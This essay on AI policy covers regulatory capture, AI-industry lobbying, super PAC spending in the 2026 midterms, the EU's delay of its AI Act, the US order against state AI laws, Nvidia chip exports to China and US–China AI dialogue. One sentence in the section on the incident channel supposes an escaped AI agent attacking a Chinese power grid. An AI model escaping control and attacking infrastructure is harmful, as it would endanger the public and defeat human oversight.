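The experts interviewed disagreed about how serious a problem it is when AI companies hire government staff. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Some experts thought such moves were not yet a serious problem. Others expected more of them once AI rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules.

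Most of these experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. In the textbook version of regulatory capture, by contrast, large companies seek strict rules that keep competitors out. Only three of the experts discussed competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers made little difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy.

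The counts show which channels experts noticed, but not which ones changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law.

When a federal agency asks for public comments on a possible rule, companies could overwhelm it with technical material that only they can interpret. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the rest, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

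This agrees with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But it covers only what companies say in public, so it misses private meetings. Companies may also leave out the most important thing they know.

### Lobbying

AI companies are spending much more on lobbying than they did two years ago. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

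The quarterly total may be too high. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) added up the amounts in the companies' own filings and got $5.79 million. It attributes the difference to accounting methods. Older technology companies each spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, close to their usual amounts, while Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million.

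These are small sums for companies of this size, and the companies don't all lobby for the same policies. Infobae reports that Anthropic's third-quarter filing lists a bill to restrict chip exports. Anthropic has publicly called for tighter controls on chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

In the midterm campaign, the AI industry's two main networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, disagreed about regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was not true of that campaign.

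Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections.

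Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 whom Public First backed. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its report. Leading the Future's better record means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

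Individual races are more informative:

| Race | Main spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First spent $15 million for Alex Bores, and Leading the Future $8 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law |
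| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future spent more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican | Donalds won, but came out in favour of state AI regulation |

Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, so his defeat looked like a warning to other legislators. But his industry supporters outspent his industry opponents, so money alone doesn't explain the result. The contest also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

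White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is weak evidence about AI money, because about $64 million of the $74.7 million those groups spent on losing campaigns was cryptocurrency money in Ohio's Senate race.

The two networks' totals also leave out much of what rich technology investors gave. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors have many interests besides AI, so it is unclear how much of this money was meant to influence AI policy.

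Opponents of regulation can block a bill without winning most races. A bill normally needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats from January. Even if all of them support an AI bill, at least four Republicans must join them, and President Trump could still veto it. Leading the Future may therefore achieve more by spending to keep a few senators undecided than it did by spending on the elections.

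### The laws that passed anyway

The EU and three American states adopted frontier AI laws despite lobbying. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reported.

But the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly expected companies to weaken rules, and the record fits that expectation better. California and New York both dropped mandatory outside audits, in California after industry lobbying. These changes count as capture only if the audits would have served the public, and Illinois's audits may help show whether they would have.

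Some companies publicly support regulation, as OpenAI did with California's auditing laws. Wei and colleagues heard several explanations for this. Some people in industry may sincerely want the public to be safe. A large company may also want a law that requires what it already does, since this costs it little and forces rivals to match it. It may also gain politically by supporting a rule against something unpopular that a competitor does.

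The suspicion that large developers want rules to keep out start-ups is harder to support. The California and New York laws exempt small developers from most of their requirements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to block competitors. It gives as much weight to the risk that the regulator would be influenced by other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

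A company's position on preemption is a better test of its motives, because a company that supports federal rules only if they displace stricter state laws may end up with less regulation overall. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey of public positions, describes companies as backing preemption even without an adequate federal framework, and reports an impression that they oppose regulation more strongly in private. Companies that support Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep stricter laws, will have a stronger claim to sincerity.

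### Europe's delay and American threats

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of tactics that can lead to capture. "National interest" was among the three most common justifications, along with the claims that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape. The study did not try to measure how often these arguments succeed, and governments' decisions are better evidence of that.

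The EU's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, and most will now start in December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. The Commission was also worried about competitiveness. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause.

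Birhane and colleagues point to reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the Act. The delay is easier to defend than those reports suggest, because the standards are missing. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which fall on thousands of European companies, and kept the frontier rules, which apply mostly to American developers. This is what a government protecting its own industry would do, but it also kept in place the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk.

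The United States has threatened to retaliate when the EU fines American technology companies. In September 2025 the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face restrictions in response to European digital rules. The threats did not stop the EU from fining Elon Musk's social network X that same month. But these disputes were not about the AI Act, and a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would test whether the EU is equally firm about AI.

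### The American order against state laws

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump treated state AI laws as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and refer them to a new litigation task force. He also told the department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with such laws, Broadband Breakfast reported.

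The order has achieved little directly. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department had not finished its evaluation and related work at two other agencies had stalled, according to The National Law Review. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to override state laws. Appeals to competition with China have therefore persuaded federal officials but done less to stop states from regulating AI.

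Even the Trump administration has not always put speed first. In May 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, officials considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the review of new drugs. The order Trump signed in June was much milder.

If Trump really believes, as he has said, that the danger of AI destroying the world is a "hoax", rivalry with China only partly explains his policy. An official who sees no danger doesn't think he is giving up safety to gain an advantage over China, and better evidence about the risks might persuade him. An official who knowingly accepts the danger would need an assurance that China would hold back too.

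### Chip exports to China

The United States can strongly influence AI development in China because American companies design the best AI chips. In October 2022 it restricted their export to China, mainly to slow the country's military use of AI. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration loosened the export controls on chips. It agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, Lau and colleagues report. The government would take a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. The sales were worth far more to Nvidia than the lobbying cost, though the timing doesn't prove that the lobbying worked.

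Supporters of the chip sales to China argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. Opponents replied that China's laboratories and armed forces needed the chips more than America needed the money. Both arguments concern national advantage, not whether the buyers would develop AI safely.

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

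A rough calculation shows what Tencent's share could do if all of it were H200s:

1. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. In a large training run it might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴.
2. Together, 150,000 of them would perform about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
3. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would take about 19 days.

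None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals still undermine the administration's case against state AI laws. If the administration believes that requiring safety plans and incident reports would endanger America's lead, it is hard to see why it would approve selling a rival enough chips to train frontier models. Nvidia's commercial interests explain both policies better than fear of China does, because Nvidia would gain from light regulation at home and from sales abroad.

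In November the government began to tighten the controls again. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply China, and to six other companies. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

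Members of both parties also tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. The push gained strength from reports that American intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang of working for China. Congress was therefore willing to oppose one of the world's most valuable companies, but over espionage rather than the risks of AI itself.

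### Whether a race is unavoidable

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that rivalry makes binding international rules on much of AI "close to impossible" for now. Countries that want economic growth won't accept restrictions, and military rivals can't trust each other to keep them. It expects rapid progress only after a crisis like the Chernobyl accident, which led to international rules on nuclear safety. The ozone treaty is a partial exception, but countries were not competing militarily over ozone.

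Rivals can still agree on narrow matters when both benefit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. An incident channel requires little trust because both governments would want to use it. If an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid, for example, both would want Beijing to know quickly that the American military had not sent it.

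The dialogue is evidence that the two governments recognise a shared danger, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow down or admit inspectors. Some smaller countries want to go further. Finland, Norway and others have backed an international body to monitor AI, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised also asked them to support the Canadian proposal. Such a body could study published models and reported incidents without American or Chinese help, but it could inspect the leading laboratories only if their governments allowed it.

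The EU is also renewing its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Uuk, Brussels hopes Trump's midterm losses will make an agreement easier to reach. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said reaching one would take time.

### Tabarrok's prediction so far

Tabarrok predicted that governments would pursue national advantage at the expense of safety, and the American federal government mostly has. It tried to remove state safety laws, citing leadership in AI, and has adopted no binding safety rules for frontier developers. Its export controls on Anthropic's models applied only to foreigners. The H200 approvals fit his prediction less well, because many national security officials and legislators saw them as giving up an advantage for money.

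The EU only partly fits the prediction. It eased the burden on its own companies, but it has kept its frontier rules and begun to question American developers about their safety.

American states are the clearest exception. California regulated frontier AI even though several leading developers have their headquarters there and could threaten to leave. States don't have foreign policies or compete with China for military power, so they have less reason to treat a safety rule as a concession to a rival. Federal preemption would move authority over AI development from governments that have been willing to regulate it to one under much more pressure to compete with other countries.
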